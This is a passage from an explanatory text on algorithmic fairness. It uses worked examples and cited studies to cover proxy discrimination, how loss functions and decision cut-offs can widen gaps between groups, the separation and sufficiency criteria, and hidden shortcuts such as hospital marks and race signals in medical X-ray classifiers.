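This is an effect of 0.72 points. The corresponding effect on the reviewers' own scores is zero because they value both degrees equally. The path-specific introduced effect is the size of the first effect minus the size of the second, or 0.72 points.

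Group averages would not have revealed the problem. The reviewers' scores for men and women differ by 2 points on average and the model's by only 0.72, so the introduced total variation, which is the model's gap minus the reviewers', is −1.28. By that measure the model is fairer than the reviewers, and for some people it is. A woman with a maths degree gets 5.6 instead of the 4 the reviewers would have given her. But a man with a statistics degree drops from 6 to 4.4, and the model now penalises every statistician for belonging to a field with many women.

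In a variant, the reviewers ignore gender and reward coding experience, which is relevant to the job and more common among men. If coding experience shifts the averages for men and women by the same amounts as before, the model still scores statistics at 4.4. The labels are now arguably fair, but the degree carries the same penalty. Giving the model each applicant's coding experience would remove the penalty, because the degree would then add no information.

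In this variant, the pooled formula also does not determine whether the degree is a proxy for gender or for coding experience, because splitting the average score of statisticians by either attribute gives the same sum, 4.4.

### Guessing without responding

The degree lies on a directed path from gender to the score, but a predictor can guess an attribute without any such path. For example, a shop might predict how much each customer will spend on a religious festival from the customer's dialect alone. The region where people grew up influences both their dialect and their religion.

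```
          ┌──> Dialect ───> Predicted spending ──┐
Region ───┤                                      ├──> Accuracy
          └──> Religion ──> Spending ────────────┘
```

Suppose two regions have equal populations. In the north, 80% of people follow the religion and 90% speak the northern dialect. In the south, the figures are 20% and 10%. Within each region, dialect and religion are unrelated. Followers spend 100 on the festival and everyone else spends nothing.

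Nine in ten speakers of the northern dialect come from the north, so 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 74% of them follow the religion. The best prediction is therefore 74 for them and 26 for speakers of the southern dialect. Followers of the religion mostly speak the northern dialect, so their average prediction is 61.5, compared with 38.5 for everyone else.

If a customer converted, their actual spending would change by 100, but the prediction would stay the same because conversion doesn't alter dialect. So there is no response incentive on religion, although there is one on region. The model also satisfies counterfactual fairness towards religion. *Avoiding Discrimination through Causal Reasoning* (Kilbertus, Rojas-Carulla and colleagues, 2017) makes the general point that banning directed paths from an attribute to a prediction still allows the two to be statistically dependent.

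Conversely, the grade predictor responds to race but does not use a guess about race to make its predictions. The following table compares these cases with the model of recorded car accidents, whose inputs were marital status and address.

| Input and withheld attribute | Would supplying the attribute help? | Do the inputs reveal anything about it? | Could changing it change the prediction? |
|---|---|---|---|
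| High school; race | No | Yes | Yes |
| Degree; gender | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Dialect; religion | Yes | Yes | No |
| Marital status and address; age | Yes | No | No |

A guess at the attribute affects the predictions only if the first two answers are both yes. The shop's model may be acceptable to someone who objects to treating people differently *because of* their religion, but not to someone who worries about a religious minority getting worse offers on average. The test for response incentives won't detect that second problem.

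### What counts as a proxy

The degree can be called a proxy for gender and the dialect a proxy for religion, though researchers disagree about what makes an input a proxy. Tschantz distinguishes claims about a correlation, such as "Zip code is a proxy for race in lending", from claims about what a model does, such as "The credit scoring model uses zip code as a proxy for race".

Defining a proxy by correlation alone is too broad. A genetic test for the sickle haemoglobin variant is correlated with race, so a model that uses the test to predict sickle cell anaemia would count as relying on a proxy for race. Tschantz finds that odd, since the test is directly relevant to the disease and race is much less relevant.

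Kilbertus and colleagues use causal structure instead. For them, a proxy is a variable that the sensitive attribute influences and that people have chosen to label as a proxy, such as a name or the language someone speaks at home. A predictor R is free of proxy discrimination based on a proxy P if

P(R | do(P = p)) = P(R | do(P = p′))

for all values p and p′. An advantage of this definition is that it requires interventions only on the proxy. Nobody is sure what it would mean to change a person's race and leave the rest of their life alone, but anyone can change the name on a CV. The predictor may even receive the proxy, provided that the proxy's influences cancel, as those of race did in the red-car example.

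This definition excludes the dialect, which religion does not influence. In a similar example from Tschantz, Walmart could use willingness to gather shopping carts as a sign that an applicant won't have high healthcare costs. Good health causes both, and neither causes the other, yet most people would call the willingness a proxy. The definition also leaves the labelling to human judgement. Ashurst and colleagues suggest using their path-specific measure to guide that judgement, because it shows when a harmless-looking input such as a degree carries an amplified effect.

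The legal scholars Anya Prince and Daniel Schwarcz, whom Tschantz quotes, say that a neutral practice amounts to proxy discrimination when its usefulness derives at least partly from its disparate impact on a protected group. They call it intentional if the decision-maker chooses the practice for that reason, and unintentional if ordinary training selects it because it improves accuracy. In their example, members of a certain Facebook group make more insurance claims because many have a genetic predisposition to cancer. If the insurer's model included the predisposition, membership would probably no longer help predict claims.

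Tschantz reads this as the statistical condition that the input no longer helps to predict the target once we know the attribute. In the linear model, this means β = 0, so the input's whole weight comes from γδ. The degree in the CV example and the dialect both meet the condition. High school doesn't, because it still predicts grades among applicants of the same race. In the coding variant, however, the degree meets the condition for both gender and coding experience, so the condition is not a complete answer.

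Sonna and Grastien (2025), in *On Explaining Proxy Discrimination and Unfairness in Individual Decisions*, define proxies through logic instead of probability. One variable is a proxy for another if, in some context, learning its value lets us deduce the other's value, and the context alone does not. In their example, from a German data set on credit risk, all applicants who are single and wanted a car loan are men. For one male applicant whom a model rates as a good risk, one minimal set of features that guarantees this rating consists of his age, savings, loan duration, loan purpose and marital status. The set doesn't include gender, but only men in the data can match it, so Sonna and Grastien count it as a factor of proxy discrimination.

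They also prove that whenever a proxy exists, one can build two models that agree on every real person, though only one uses the protected attribute directly, so checking a model for direct use of the attribute is not enough. The definition's weakness is that it requires certainty. Under it, a degree whose graduates are 80% male implies nothing about any one graduate, and a single woman with a car loan would break the rule in the German data.

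### Measuring what the inputs reveal

Other proposals measure how strongly the inputs indicate the attribute. *Proxy Discrimination After Students for Fair Admissions* (Fagan, 2025) proposes a legal test in which a court would compare the available decision tools and favour the one with the weakest total proxy power. The test needs a way to compute that total, and inputs can reveal much more together than separately. For example, Tschantz notes that the language someone speaks at home is much stronger evidence of whether they are an immigrant once we know which country the home is in.

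Ceccon, Cornacchia and colleagues (2025), in *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies*, trained a second classifier to predict the protected attribute from all the inputs together. They scored it by the probability that it ranks a random member of one group above a random member of the other, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The score ranged from 0.68 for ethnicity in an employment data set to 0.998 for gender in chest X-rays.

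They then changed positive training labels to negative ones in the disadvantaged group, and compared how often the resulting models recognised true positives in each group. When all of that group's positive labels were flipped, the gap between the groups grew from 0.01 to 0.48 for the X-rays. For employment it grew from 0.05 to 0.09, which was not a statistically significant change. The pooled formula explains the difference. Labels biased against one group make E[Y | x, a] differ between groups. If the inputs reveal the group, the model can lower its predictions mainly for that group's members, but if they reveal less, it lowers them for everyone. In the employment data, the model did become worse at recognising positives in the advantaged group too, while in the X-rays that group was barely affected. On a data set about income, removing the inputs most closely correlated with gender also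 weakened the effect of the flipped labels.

Sharma, in *Now You See Me Now You Don't* (November 2026), tests inputs one at a time. For each value or range of values of an input, the test computes the share of people who belong to the protected group, and it flags the input if the largest share reaches a threshold

T = Bπ / (1 − π + Bπ)

Here π is the group's share of the whole population, and B, the strength of evidence required, is how many times more common the range must be among members than among non-members. If B = 19 and the group makes up 20% of the population, the threshold is about 83%.

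On artificial data, this test found proxies that average measures of association missed. When an input revealed group membership only within a narrow range of its values, the largest share was 0.78 at one strong setting, while the ordinary correlation was 0.02. On the UCI Adult data, a standard set of census records, the test flagged "husband" as a proxy for male, "wife" for female, and birth in China, India or Vietnam for Asian-Pacific Islander. Mutual information, an average measure, ranked birth in the United States above birth in any of those three countries.

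Sharma also trained a second model to adjust a flagged input so that no range of its values stood out. In survey data on Californian incomes, people whose race was recorded as "some other race" made up about 12% of the population but 29% of those without a high-school diploma. This was enough to flag education with B set at 3. At one setting, the adjustment brought the largest share down to about 16%, and the income model kept about three quarters of the accuracy it would have lost without education. These results come from artificial and public data, not real lending decisions. Sharma works for the lending company Upstart, which funded the research and has patents pending on the methods.

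The test deliberately excludes the target, so an input's result is the same whatever the model predicts. It therefore can't show whether a model uses what an input reveals. If the two degrees in the CV example are equally common, a maths degree is four times as common among men as among women. At B = 19 the degree would pass the test, even though its entire effect on the score comes from gender.

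The test also does not cover combined proxies, as Sharma acknowledges. Suppose two inputs are each 0 or 1 with equal probability, independently, and someone belongs to the group exactly when the two differ. Neither input alone reveals anything about membership, so both pass at any B above 1, even though together they determine it with certainty. A joint classifier can find this pattern only if it is flexible enough, and the logistic regression that Ceccon and colleagues used for their tabular data would score no better than chance.

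In 2023, Everitt and colleagues, writing for the Causal Incentives Working Group, called a formal understanding of proxies an "important open question". They thought that value of information and response incentives gave clues, but not the full conditions under which a system has an incentive to use one variable as a proxy for another. Later proposals are narrower. Sharma measures what a single input can reveal. Sonna and Grastien cover cases where the attribute can be inferred with certainty, and still describe the general account as unsettled. Neither proposal determines whether the degree in the coding variant is a proxy for gender or for coding experience. Tschantz doubts that one definition could cover all these cases, and concludes that "proxy discrimination" refers to a cluster of related concerns.

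## How the loss function can create group differences that the labels lack

The CV model penalised statisticians unfairly, yet it produced a smaller average gap between men and women than the human reviewers had. Other models produce larger gaps between groups than the labels contain, sometimes when the labels show no difference at all. These gaps arise partly from the inputs and partly from the loss function, which determines how an optimal predictor treats uncertain cases.

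Ashurst and colleagues measure the change with introduced total variation. For two groups, it is

|average prediction in group 1 − average prediction in group 0| − |average label in group 1 − average label in group 0|

A positive value means the model widens the gap in the labels, and a negative value means the model narrows it. A perfectly accurate predictor gets zero even if the labels are grossly unfair, so a zero doesn't show that a model is fair. An auditor can calculate the measure from the predictions, labels and group memberships, without drawing a diagram.

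The absolute values can hide a reversal. If the labels favour men by 2 points and the predictions favour women by 2 points, introduced total variation is zero. *BRIDGE the Gap* (2026), on the automated scoring of work by English learners, uses a similar measure that keeps the signs. It calculates the gap between English learners and other students in how often they receive a high score, then subtracts the gap in the labels from the gap in the model's scores. In the example above, a signed measure would give −4.

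### From a gap of 0.012 to a gap of 0.6

Suppose a model predicts whether job applicants will pass a hiring test, and its only input is a degree in maths or statistics. In this example from Ashurst and colleagues, 80% of the men and 20% of the women studied maths. Maths graduates pass 51% of the time and statistics graduates 49%, whatever their gender. The pass rates are then

men: 0.8 × 0.51 + 0.2 × 0.49 = 0.506

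women: 0.2 × 0.51 + 0.8 × 0.49 = 0.494

so the label gap is 0.012. Under squared error, the best predictions are 0.51 for maths and 0.49 for statistics. Their averages for men and women equal the pass rates, and introduced total variation is zero.

Under zero-one loss, the best prediction is whichever result is more likely, so the best model predicts a pass (1) for every maths graduate and a fail (0) for every statistician, although nearly half the statisticians would pass. The average prediction is 0.8 for men and 0.2 for women. This gap of 0.6 is fifty times the gap in the labels, and the introduced total variation is 0.588.

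Zero-one loss has this effect because it doesn't reward expressing doubt. A 51% chance of passing and a 99% chance both lead to the output "pass", and a small step across 50% reverses the output. Applicants with and without the degree have almost the same chance of passing, but their chances fall on opposite sides of 50%. If men and women apply in equal numbers, the rule is right 51% of the time, whereas predicting "pass" for everyone would be right 50% of the time. Minimizing the loss therefore produces a gap of 60 percentage points between men and women while raising accuracy by only one point.

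### Turning a probability into a decision

Training with squared error doesn't prevent the gap between groups if someone later uses a cut-off to turn the probabilities into decisions. An employer that accepts everyone with a prediction of at least 0.5 makes the same decisions as the zero-one rule, with the same gap.

Plecko and Bareinboim (2024), in *Mind the Gap*, isolate the part of the group difference that the cut-off adds. For each person, they subtract the predicted probability from the final 0 or 1 and call the result the margin complement. Here it is 1 − 0.51 = 0.49 for maths graduates and 0 − 0.49 = −0.49 for statisticians. Men therefore average 0.8 × 0.49 − 0.2 × 0.49 = 0.294, and women average −0.294. The difference between these averages, 0.588, is the introduced total variation. The remaining 0.012 comes from the labels.

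A cut-off can also shrink a gap. If maths graduates passed 90% of the time and statisticians 60%, the label gap would be 0.18, but everyone would be above the cut-off and be accepted, so there would be no gap in acceptances. The effect depends on where the groups' probabilities lie relative to the cut-off, so a developer can't predict it from the size of the label gap alone.

One way to preserve the original gap is to accept each applicant at random with the predicted probability. In the hiring example, this loses nearly all the extra accuracy, since the random rule is right only 50.02% of the time. Two applicants with the same degree can also get different answers. Some tasks avoid the problem because the output is naturally a quantity, such as the sum an insurer pays a customer.

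Plecko and Bareinboim argue that regulators should decide explicitly whether rounding may widen a gap. US discrimination law allows some criteria that disadvantage a group if the business needs them. Under what they call weak business necessity, a decision rule could pass on differences in the outcome but not add to them by rounding. Under strong business necessity, it could do both. They also applied their method to 2018 US census data, using a model that predicted which government employees earned more than $50,000. Gender had a direct effect on the predictions, one that did not run through recorded factors such as education. Part of that effect was already present in earnings, and the 50% cut-off added to it in men's favour.

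Zero-one loss can distort the predicted total for each class even when nobody is comparing groups. When the inputs predict the label only weakly, the guess most likely to be right is usually the more common class, so an optimal classifier predicts that class more often than it occurs. *Feature-Wise Bias Amplification* (Leino, Black and colleagues, 2018) found this in four public data sets. In one on drug consumption, 78% of the cases belonged to the more common class, but the classifier assigned about 90% to it. The paper also shows that any correction of this excess makes an already optimal classifier less accurate.

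### Which diagrams allow a wider gap

Ashurst and colleagues prove a graphical criterion that covers every loss function. A diagram allows introduced total variation if and only if some requisite input has an open path to the sensitive attribute when nothing else is known. "Allows" means that, in some world that fits the diagram, every optimal predictor widens the gap.

The path doesn't have to follow the arrows. In the shop example, dialect has an open path to religion through the region where a customer grew up, so the diagram meets the criterion even though it rules out a response incentive on religion.

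If no requisite input has such a path, some optimal predictor uses only inputs that are unrelated to the attribute. Its average prediction is the same in both groups, so the gap is zero and can't be wider than the gap in the labels. To prove the converse, Ashurst and colleagues take each diagram that meets the criterion and construct a world in which optimal predictions have a wider gap than the labels. For simple diagrams, the construction resembles the hiring test with zero-one loss.

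The criterion is stricter for losses that make it optimal to predict the expected label. These losses, which Ashurst and colleagues call P-admissible, include squared error and cross-entropy. For such a loss, a diagram can allow introduced total variation only if the predictor also does not receive the attribute and the attribute has an open path to the score given the inputs. Together, these two added conditions mean that the diagram admits value of information for the attribute.

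The proof takes one line. Write x for the inputs, Y for the label and a for a person's group. The average prediction in group a is

E[ E[Y | x] | a ] = E[ E[Y | x, a] | a ] = E[Y | a]

The middle step replaces the best prediction that ignores the attribute with the best prediction that uses it. This is valid if the attribute is already among the inputs or doesn't improve the prediction they give. In either case, each group's average prediction equals its average label, so the model reproduces the label gap exactly.

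In the hiring test, gender affects the result only through the degree. The predictor knows the degree, so gender adds no information about the result, and squared error can't widen the gap whatever the pass rates are. The CV model meets both further conditions, because the reviewers treated men and women with the same degree differently, yet it narrowed the gap by 1.28 points. The conditions are necessary for the gap to widen but don't guarantee it, and a diagram that meets them may fit many cases in which the gap shrinks.

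### Equal labels and unequal predictions

Under squared error, a model can widen a gap between two groups even when their labels are the same. Ashurst and colleagues show this with a music course, an example adapted from Chiappa and Isaac's *A Causal Bayesian Networks Viewpoint on Fairness* (2019). Students take one test at the start of the course and another at the end. A model uses only the first result to predict whether they will pass the final test.

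```
Gender ───> First test <─── Aptitude ───> Final test
                │                              │
                v                              v
         Predicted result ────────────────> Accuracy
```

Half the students are women, and half of each gender have high aptitude. Students with high aptitude pass the final test 95% of the time and the others 5%, regardless of gender, so exactly half the women and half the men pass. The first test is biased because, among students with high aptitude, all the men pass it but only 90% of the women do. Students with low aptitude pass it 5% of the time.

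Without the first test result, gender carries no information about the final test, because the path between them is blocked at the first test, a common effect of gender and aptitude. The predictor receives that result, which opens the path. Among people who failed the first test, a woman is more likely than a man to be a good musician, since no man with high aptitude fails it.

Without gender, the best predictor has to average over men and women. Overall, 95% of the students who pass the first test have high aptitude, and 5% of those who fail it do. The predictions under squared error are therefore

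pass: 0.95 × 0.95 + 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.905

fail: 0.05 × 0.95 + 0.95 × 0.05 = 0.095

Only 47.5% of women pass the first test, compared with 52.5% of men. The average prediction is thus 0.480 for women and 0.520 for men, a gap of 0.04 that the labels lack. Under zero-one loss, the prediction equals the first test's result, so the gap is 0.05.

If the predictor receives gender, it can treat the two groups separately. Among women, 94.7% of those who pass the first test have high aptitude, and so do 9.5% of those who fail. For men, the figures are 95.2% and 0%.

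| First test | Gender | Zero-one loss | Squared error | Squared error, gender supplied |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pass | Woman | 1 | 0.905 | 0.903 |
| Pass | Man | 1 | 0.905 | 0.907 |
| Fail | Woman | 0 | 0.095 | 0.136 |
| Fail | Man | 0 | 0.095 | 0.050 |
| Introduced total variation | | 0.05 | 0.04 | 0 |

The published table in Ashurst and colleagues gives 0.01 instead of 0.050 for men who fail, which must be a mistake. Men with low aptitude pass the final test 5% of the time, and with 0.01 the men's average would be 0.48 instead of 0.5.

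### Why supplying the attribute removes the pressure

The music example illustrates a general theorem. If the predictor receives the sensitive attribute and the loss rewards predicting the expected label, the predictor has no incentive to widen the gap between groups in any world that fits the diagram. The one-line proof still applies because its middle step always holds when the attribute is an input.

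An identity from Elzayn and Goldin (2026), in *An Accounting Identity for Algorithmic Fairness*, shows where the gap comes from. They consider scores that are right on average, so that 30% of all the people with a score of 0.3 have a positive label. For such scores,

Cov(Y, G) = δ + Cov(Z, G)

where Z is the score, G is group membership coded as 0 or 1, and Cov is the covariance, which for two groups is proportional to the gap between their averages. The term δ is a weighted average of how much the labels differ between the groups among people with the same score. A score can therefore change the gap only if the same score means different things for different groups. In the music example, students who fail the first test all get 0.095, but 13.6% of the women and 5% of the men go on to pass. Supplying gender gives each group its own accurate score, so δ becomes zero and the prediction gap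 has to match the label gap.

This lowers some people's predictions while raising others'. Ashurst and colleagues point to the women who pass the first test, whose prediction drops from 0.905 to 0.903. A talented woman who passed despite the test's bias might reasonably resent losing even that much because of her gender. The prediction for men who fail drops much more, from 0.095 to 0.050, although the new prediction is accurate for men with that result.

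Supplying gender to the model makes the average predictions for men and women equal, but high-aptitude women, whom the first test put at an unfair disadvantage, remain about as far behind equally able men as before. Their average prediction rises only from 0.824 to 0.826, while high-aptitude men get 0.907. Nearly all of the benefit goes to low-aptitude women, whose average rises from 0.14 to 0.17, while that of low-aptitude men falls from 0.14 to 0.09.

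The predictor can't do better, because the first test gives it less information about women than about men. Some of the women who failed are good musicians, but the predictor can't identify them. In Chiappa and Isaac's original version, the first test is a continuous score equal to aptitude plus a fixed adjustment for gender, each multiplied by a constant. A linear predictor that receives gender can subtract the adjustment and recover each student's aptitude exactly, much as the insurer that knew a driver's race could subtract it from redness. A pass or fail result lacks the information needed for this correction.

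The theorem also doesn't cover zero-one loss. When the model is given gender, women who pass the first test still have a better than even chance of passing the final one, and women who fail it still have a worse than even chance. The best all-or-nothing prediction doesn't change for any student, and the gap stays at 0.05. A music school that trained a model with squared error, included gender as an input and then applied a 50% cut-off would have collected sensitive data for no benefit.

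Even under squared error, supplying gender improves accuracy only slightly, reducing the error by about 1%, from 0.0860 to 0.0851. An attribute's value of information is therefore a poor guide to how wide a gap between groups its absence creates.

### Separation and sufficiency

Two older fairness criteria also compare predictions with labels. **Separation** requires that the prediction carry no information about the attribute among people with the same label. In the music example, women who go on to pass the final test would have to get the same distribution of predictions as men who go on to pass. **Sufficiency** requires that the label carry no information about the attribute among people with the same prediction.

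These two criteria were central to a public argument about COMPAS, a tool that US courts use to estimate the risk that a defendant will reoffend. The news organisation ProPublica reported that, among defendants in Broward County, Florida, who did not reoffend, the tool had rated 44.9% of black defendants and 23.5% of white defendants as medium or high risk. This difference violates separation. The developer replied that a given rating meant about the same rate of reoffending for both groups, which is a form of sufficiency. Chiappa and Isaac object that neither criterion is appropriate if policing affects who gets arrested, because a model that copied unfair labels perfectly would satisfy both. Introduced total variation has the same weakness.

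When labels are 0 or 1 and predictions lie between 0 and 1, separation rules out a wider gap. Ashurst and colleagues show that under separation

prediction gap = label gap × (average prediction for label 1 − average prediction for label 0)

The bracket can't exceed 1 in size, so the prediction gap can't exceed the label gap. Swapping the roles of predictions and labels shows that if a model satisfies sufficiency and its predictions are 0 or 1, its prediction gap can't be smaller than the label gap.

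Sufficiency does not stop a model from widening the label gap. In the hiring test with zero-one loss, everyone with the same prediction has the same degree and therefore the same chance of passing, whatever their gender. The model therefore satisfies sufficiency, even though it multiplies the gap by fifty. An unchanged gap also does not guarantee separation. Under squared error, the hiring model reproduces the label gap, but among the applicants who pass, a larger share of the men than of the women have maths degrees, so men's predictions are still slightly higher.

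An exact relationship holds if we measure dependence with mutual information, which is zero for independent variables and grows as each reveals more about the other. Write Ŷ for the prediction, Y for the label and A for the attribute. Then

I(Ŷ; A) − I(Y; A) = I(Ŷ; A | Y) − I(Y; A | Ŷ)

The left side is the introduced mutual information. On the right, the first term is the violation of separation and the second is the violation of sufficiency. The identity holds because the total information that the label and prediction together give about the attribute is the same whether we start with the label and add what the prediction contributes, or start with the prediction and add what the label contributes.

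*Gradual (In)Compatibility of Fairness Criteria* (Hertweck and Räz, 2021) calls I(Y; A) the "legacy" because developers inherit it from the world and can't change it through their choice of predictor. Since a violation of separation can't be negative, I(Ŷ; A) and the violation of sufficiency must add up to at least the legacy. So if the labels differ between groups, a predictor can't be independent of the attribute and also satisfy sufficiency. Hertweck and Räz also trained models on three standard data sets with penalties for violating each criterion. Pushing a model towards independence improved separation, and pushing it towards separation improved independence, but pushing it towards sufficiency did not improve separation.

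Mutual information and introduced total variation can give completely different results. In the hiring test, with equal numbers of men and women, the mutual information with gender is about 0.0001 bits for the labels and 0.278 bits for the predictions. The figure for the predictions is the same under both loss functions because mutual information ignores how far apart the outputs are. The degree can be inferred from an output of 0.51 or 0.49 as surely as from an output of 1 or 0.

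The disagreement is sharper in the music example. Once the model receives gender, it gives a different prediction to each of the four kinds of student, so anyone who sees a prediction can tell the student's gender. Introduced mutual information rises to 1 bit, the highest possible value, while introduced total variation falls to zero. Sufficiency now holds, but separation fails because women who will pass the final test get an average prediction of 0.793, compared with 0.866 for men who will pass. *An Information-theoretic Approach to Distribution Shifts* (2021) uses the same identity to show that, when labels are independent of group, separation requires both sufficiency and predictions that are independent of group. Equal averages do not guarantee that independence. Supplying the attribute remedies a gap in averages, but it may worsen violations of separation.

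### How often the gap widens

The graphical criteria identify diagrams in which a wider gap is possible. To estimate how often one occurs, Ashurst and colleagues generated random diagrams with six nodes and gave each node random probabilities. They took 1,000 models that met the general criterion and computed the optimal predictor under zero-one loss. In 20% of these models, introduced total variation exceeded 0.01. It also exceeded 0.01 in 16% of 1,000 models that met the stricter conditions for losses that reward predicting the expected label. Changing the number of nodes or arrows made little difference.

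These results suggest that a wider gap does not require carefully chosen numbers. But in most of the sampled models the gap shrank, stayed the same or grew by no more than 0.01, even though all of them met the relevant criterion. Neither percentage is an estimate of how often real models widen gaps, because developers choose inputs they expect to be useful, and the links between race, schooling and income don't resemble random draws. The two percentages also come from different sets of models, so the difference between them doesn't measure the benefit of switching from zero-one loss to squared error.

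*The Overstated Cost of AI Fairness in Criminal Justice* (2026) gives an example from real data. A logistic regression model trained on the COMPAS data made predictions that were 20.58% more unequal than the data, as measured by the rate of positive outcomes for black defendants divided by the rate for everyone else. The paper infers that COMPAS itself probably amplifies the disparity by at least as much, since such models are more accurate than COMPAS. This doesn't follow, because a model that gave every defendant the same rating would be less accurate than COMPAS and have no disparity.

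A measured increase can also come from the training method rather than the loss function. Leino and colleagues trained logistic regression models on artificial data with two equally common classes, for which the best possible classifier predicts each class equally often. The trained models still favoured one class when many weakly informative inputs pointed towards it, because gradient descent, the usual training method, gave those inputs too much weight. The excess shrank as the training data grew. In an image model that classified celebrities as "attractive" or not, removing selected internal features eliminated 95% of the excess. An optimal predictor would not have this kind of excess, so a developer can remove it without losing accuracy. In the hiring test, by contrast, every rule that narrows the gap is less accurate under zero-one loss.

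## Hidden causes in medical images

The inputs in the earlier examples were named features, such as a degree or a high school, so a designer could decide whether to keep each one. An X-ray gives a model only pixel values. Even a small 224-by-224-pixel version has about 50,000 of them, and traces of the hospital, the scanner or the patient's race can be spread across them all.

In the diagram below, "referral" stands for whatever brings a patient to a particular hospital, such as how ill they are. "Anatomy" is what the image shows of the patient's body. "Marks" are signs of the hospital's equipment and habits in the image, such as the metal letters technicians place in the frame to tell left from right.

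```
Referral ───> Hospital ───> Marks ─────> Predicted disease ───> Accuracy
   │                                          ^                    ^
   v                                          │                    │
Disease ──────────────────> Anatomy ──────────┘                    │
   │                                                               │
   └───────────────────────────────────────────────────────────────┘
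```

Some hospitals receive sicker patients than others, so the marks carry information about the disease even though the hospital doesn't cause it, and anatomy doesn't block the path between the marks and the disease. The marks are therefore a requisite input, and the diagram allows a response incentive on the hospital, so moving a patient to another hospital could change the prediction without changing the patient's lungs. A radiology department can't drop the marks as easily as the university could drop the high school from its inputs, because the marks are in the same pixels as the anatomy.

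### What a mark is worth

Suppose hospitals A and B supply equal numbers of X-rays. At A, 36% of patients have the disease, and at B only 4% do. Marks on each X-ray show which hospital took it. At every hospital, a shadow on the lung appears in 75% of patients with the disease and 25% of those without it.

Researchers in this field usually score a model by its AUC, the probability that it rates a random patient with the disease above a random patient without it, counting ties as half. Random guessing gives an AUC of 0.5. Patients from A make up 90% of those with the disease and 40% of those without it, so rating patients by the mark alone gives an AUC of 0.5 + (0.9 − 0.4)/2 = 0.75. Rating them by the shadow alone also gives 0.75.

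The best predictor uses both the hospital and the shadow. At hospital A, its estimates are 63% for patients with a shadow and 16% for patients without one. At hospital B, they are 11% and 1%. A patient with clear lungs at A therefore ranks above a patient with a shadow at B.

Hospital C then uses the model. Half of its machines leave marks like A's and half leave marks like B's, regardless of who is ill.

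| Model uses | A and B together | A alone | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marks | 0.75 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Shadow | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| Both | 0.855 | 0.75 | 0.625 |

Using the marks raises the AUC by 0.105 on the pooled data but lowers it by 0.125 at C. Testing on held-out pooled images wouldn't reveal the problem, because those images have the same link between marks and disease.

### Pneumonia in three hospital systems

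Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018), in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, ran a similar comparison on 158,323 real chest X-rays. They trained neural networks on images from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) and Mount Sinai Hospital in New York, and held out images from a network of Indiana hospitals as an external test. The labels recorded pneumonia in 34.2% of the Mount Sinai images, 1.2% of the NIH images and 1.0% of the Indiana images. Ranking the pooled Mount Sinai and NIH test images by hospital alone predicted pneumonia with an AUC of 0.861.

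A separate network identified the hospital correctly for more than 99.9% of the NIH and Mount Sinai images. The pneumonia network trained on both hospitals scored 0.931 on new images from the two together, but only 0.805 on Mount Sinai alone and 0.733 on NIH alone. The combined score overstated how well the network could separate sick from healthy patients within any one hospital. That overstatement, rather than harm from pooling, mainly explains the drop to 0.815 in Indiana, where networks trained on a single hospital scored only 0.756 and 0.725.

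To isolate the effect of the disease rates, Zech and colleagues built training sets with 10,000 patients from each hospital and an overall pneumonia rate of 5%. When both hospitals had that rate, the network scored 0.739 on new images from the two hospitals and 0.732 on images from Indiana. When the rates were 9.9% at Mount Sinai and 0.1% at NIH, it scored 0.899 on the two hospitals' images and 0.641 on Indiana's. The Indiana set had only 39 pneumonia cases, and the confidence intervals around 0.732 and 0.641 overlap, so the gain at the training hospitals is better established than the loss in Indiana.

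Cropping out the metal letters wouldn't have stopped a network from identifying the hospital. When the team divided NIH images into 49 regions, an average of 36 were each enough to identify it with at least 95% certainty. Training on images from a single hospital doesn't reliably avoid the problem either. Within Mount Sinai, a network could tell portable X-rays taken on the wards from those taken in the emergency department without error, and pneumonia was more common on the wards (41.1% against 32.8%). The two departments used machines from different manufacturers, and the archive stored the emergency images with inverted colours. The researchers noticed this only when they inspected the images by hand.

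### COVID-19 and worst-case confounding

In the worst case, every positive image comes from one source and every negative image from another. A model can then get a perfect score in training from the marks alone, without learning anything about the disease. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020), in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, found that several published COVID-19 detectors had used training data close to this. They reproduced the approach with 408 positive images from scientific publications and websites, and 112,120 negative images from the NIH. They also built a second data set from hospitals around Valencia, Spain, which they expected to be safer because all the images came from one region.

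DeGrave and colleagues report that networks trained on either set had AUCs above 0.99 on new images from the same set, but only 0.76 and 0.70 on images from the other set. This roughly halved the networks' margin above chance, though the Allen School (2021), the computer science school at the researchers' university, described it as accuracy falling by half.

The team then edited images to see what the networks relied on. In one negative image, they replaced the letter marking left or right with one from a positive image. The predicted probability of COVID-19 rose from about one in a million to about one half. Swapping random patches of the same size had much less effect. Moving a patient's shoulders to the top of the frame, where they tended to appear in the positive images, also raised the prediction.

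*Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* (2023) looked for such clues in the data rather than in the disease models. Its networks could separate positive from negative images by sharpness or contrast in COVIDx, an early public collection, but not in three collections curated by medical professionals. This result rules out only those two shortcuts in the three curated collections.

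Testing a model at a new hospital can miss shortcuts that also work there. DeGrave and colleagues point out that networks recognise a patient's sex at new hospitals too, so a detector that used sex as a clue might still score well. Zech and colleagues give a more troubling example. Doctors treat a collapsed lung by inserting a chest tube, and a network can learn to detect the tube instead. This shortcut would work on past images from almost any hospital but fail in an emergency department, where the patients who most need a diagnosis don't have a tube yet.

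The COVID-19 detectors may not have harmed many patients. DeGrave told the Allen School that clinical use was probably rare or nonexistent, since doctors mostly relied on laboratory tests.

### Race in the image

*AI recognition of patient race in medical imaging* (Gichoya, Banerjee and colleagues, 2022) showed that neural networks can tell a patient's race from an X-ray, which radiologists generally believed they couldn't do themselves. Networks trained on patients' self-reported race achieved AUCs between 0.91 and 0.98 on chest X-rays from hospitals they hadn't been trained on. They also recognised race in CT scans and mammograms, though less accurately.

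The researchers looked for an explanation of how the networks identified race but didn't find one. Models that received age, sex, disease and body build instead of the image scored no higher than 0.65. The networks usually did almost as well with one ninth of an X-ray as with the whole. They even succeeded on images filtered so heavily that the radiologists on the team couldn't tell they were X-rays. Blacking out one suspicious region, as one might with a hospital's metal letters, is therefore unlikely to hide race.

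The result may not hold for every kind of image. *Confounders mediate AI prediction of demographics in medical imaging* (2022) reports that networks predicted age and sex accurately from ultrasound videos of the heart, but predicted race less accurately, and their race predictions carried over poorly between institutions. The researchers concluded that the networks predicted race by recognising other characteristics that differ between racial groups.

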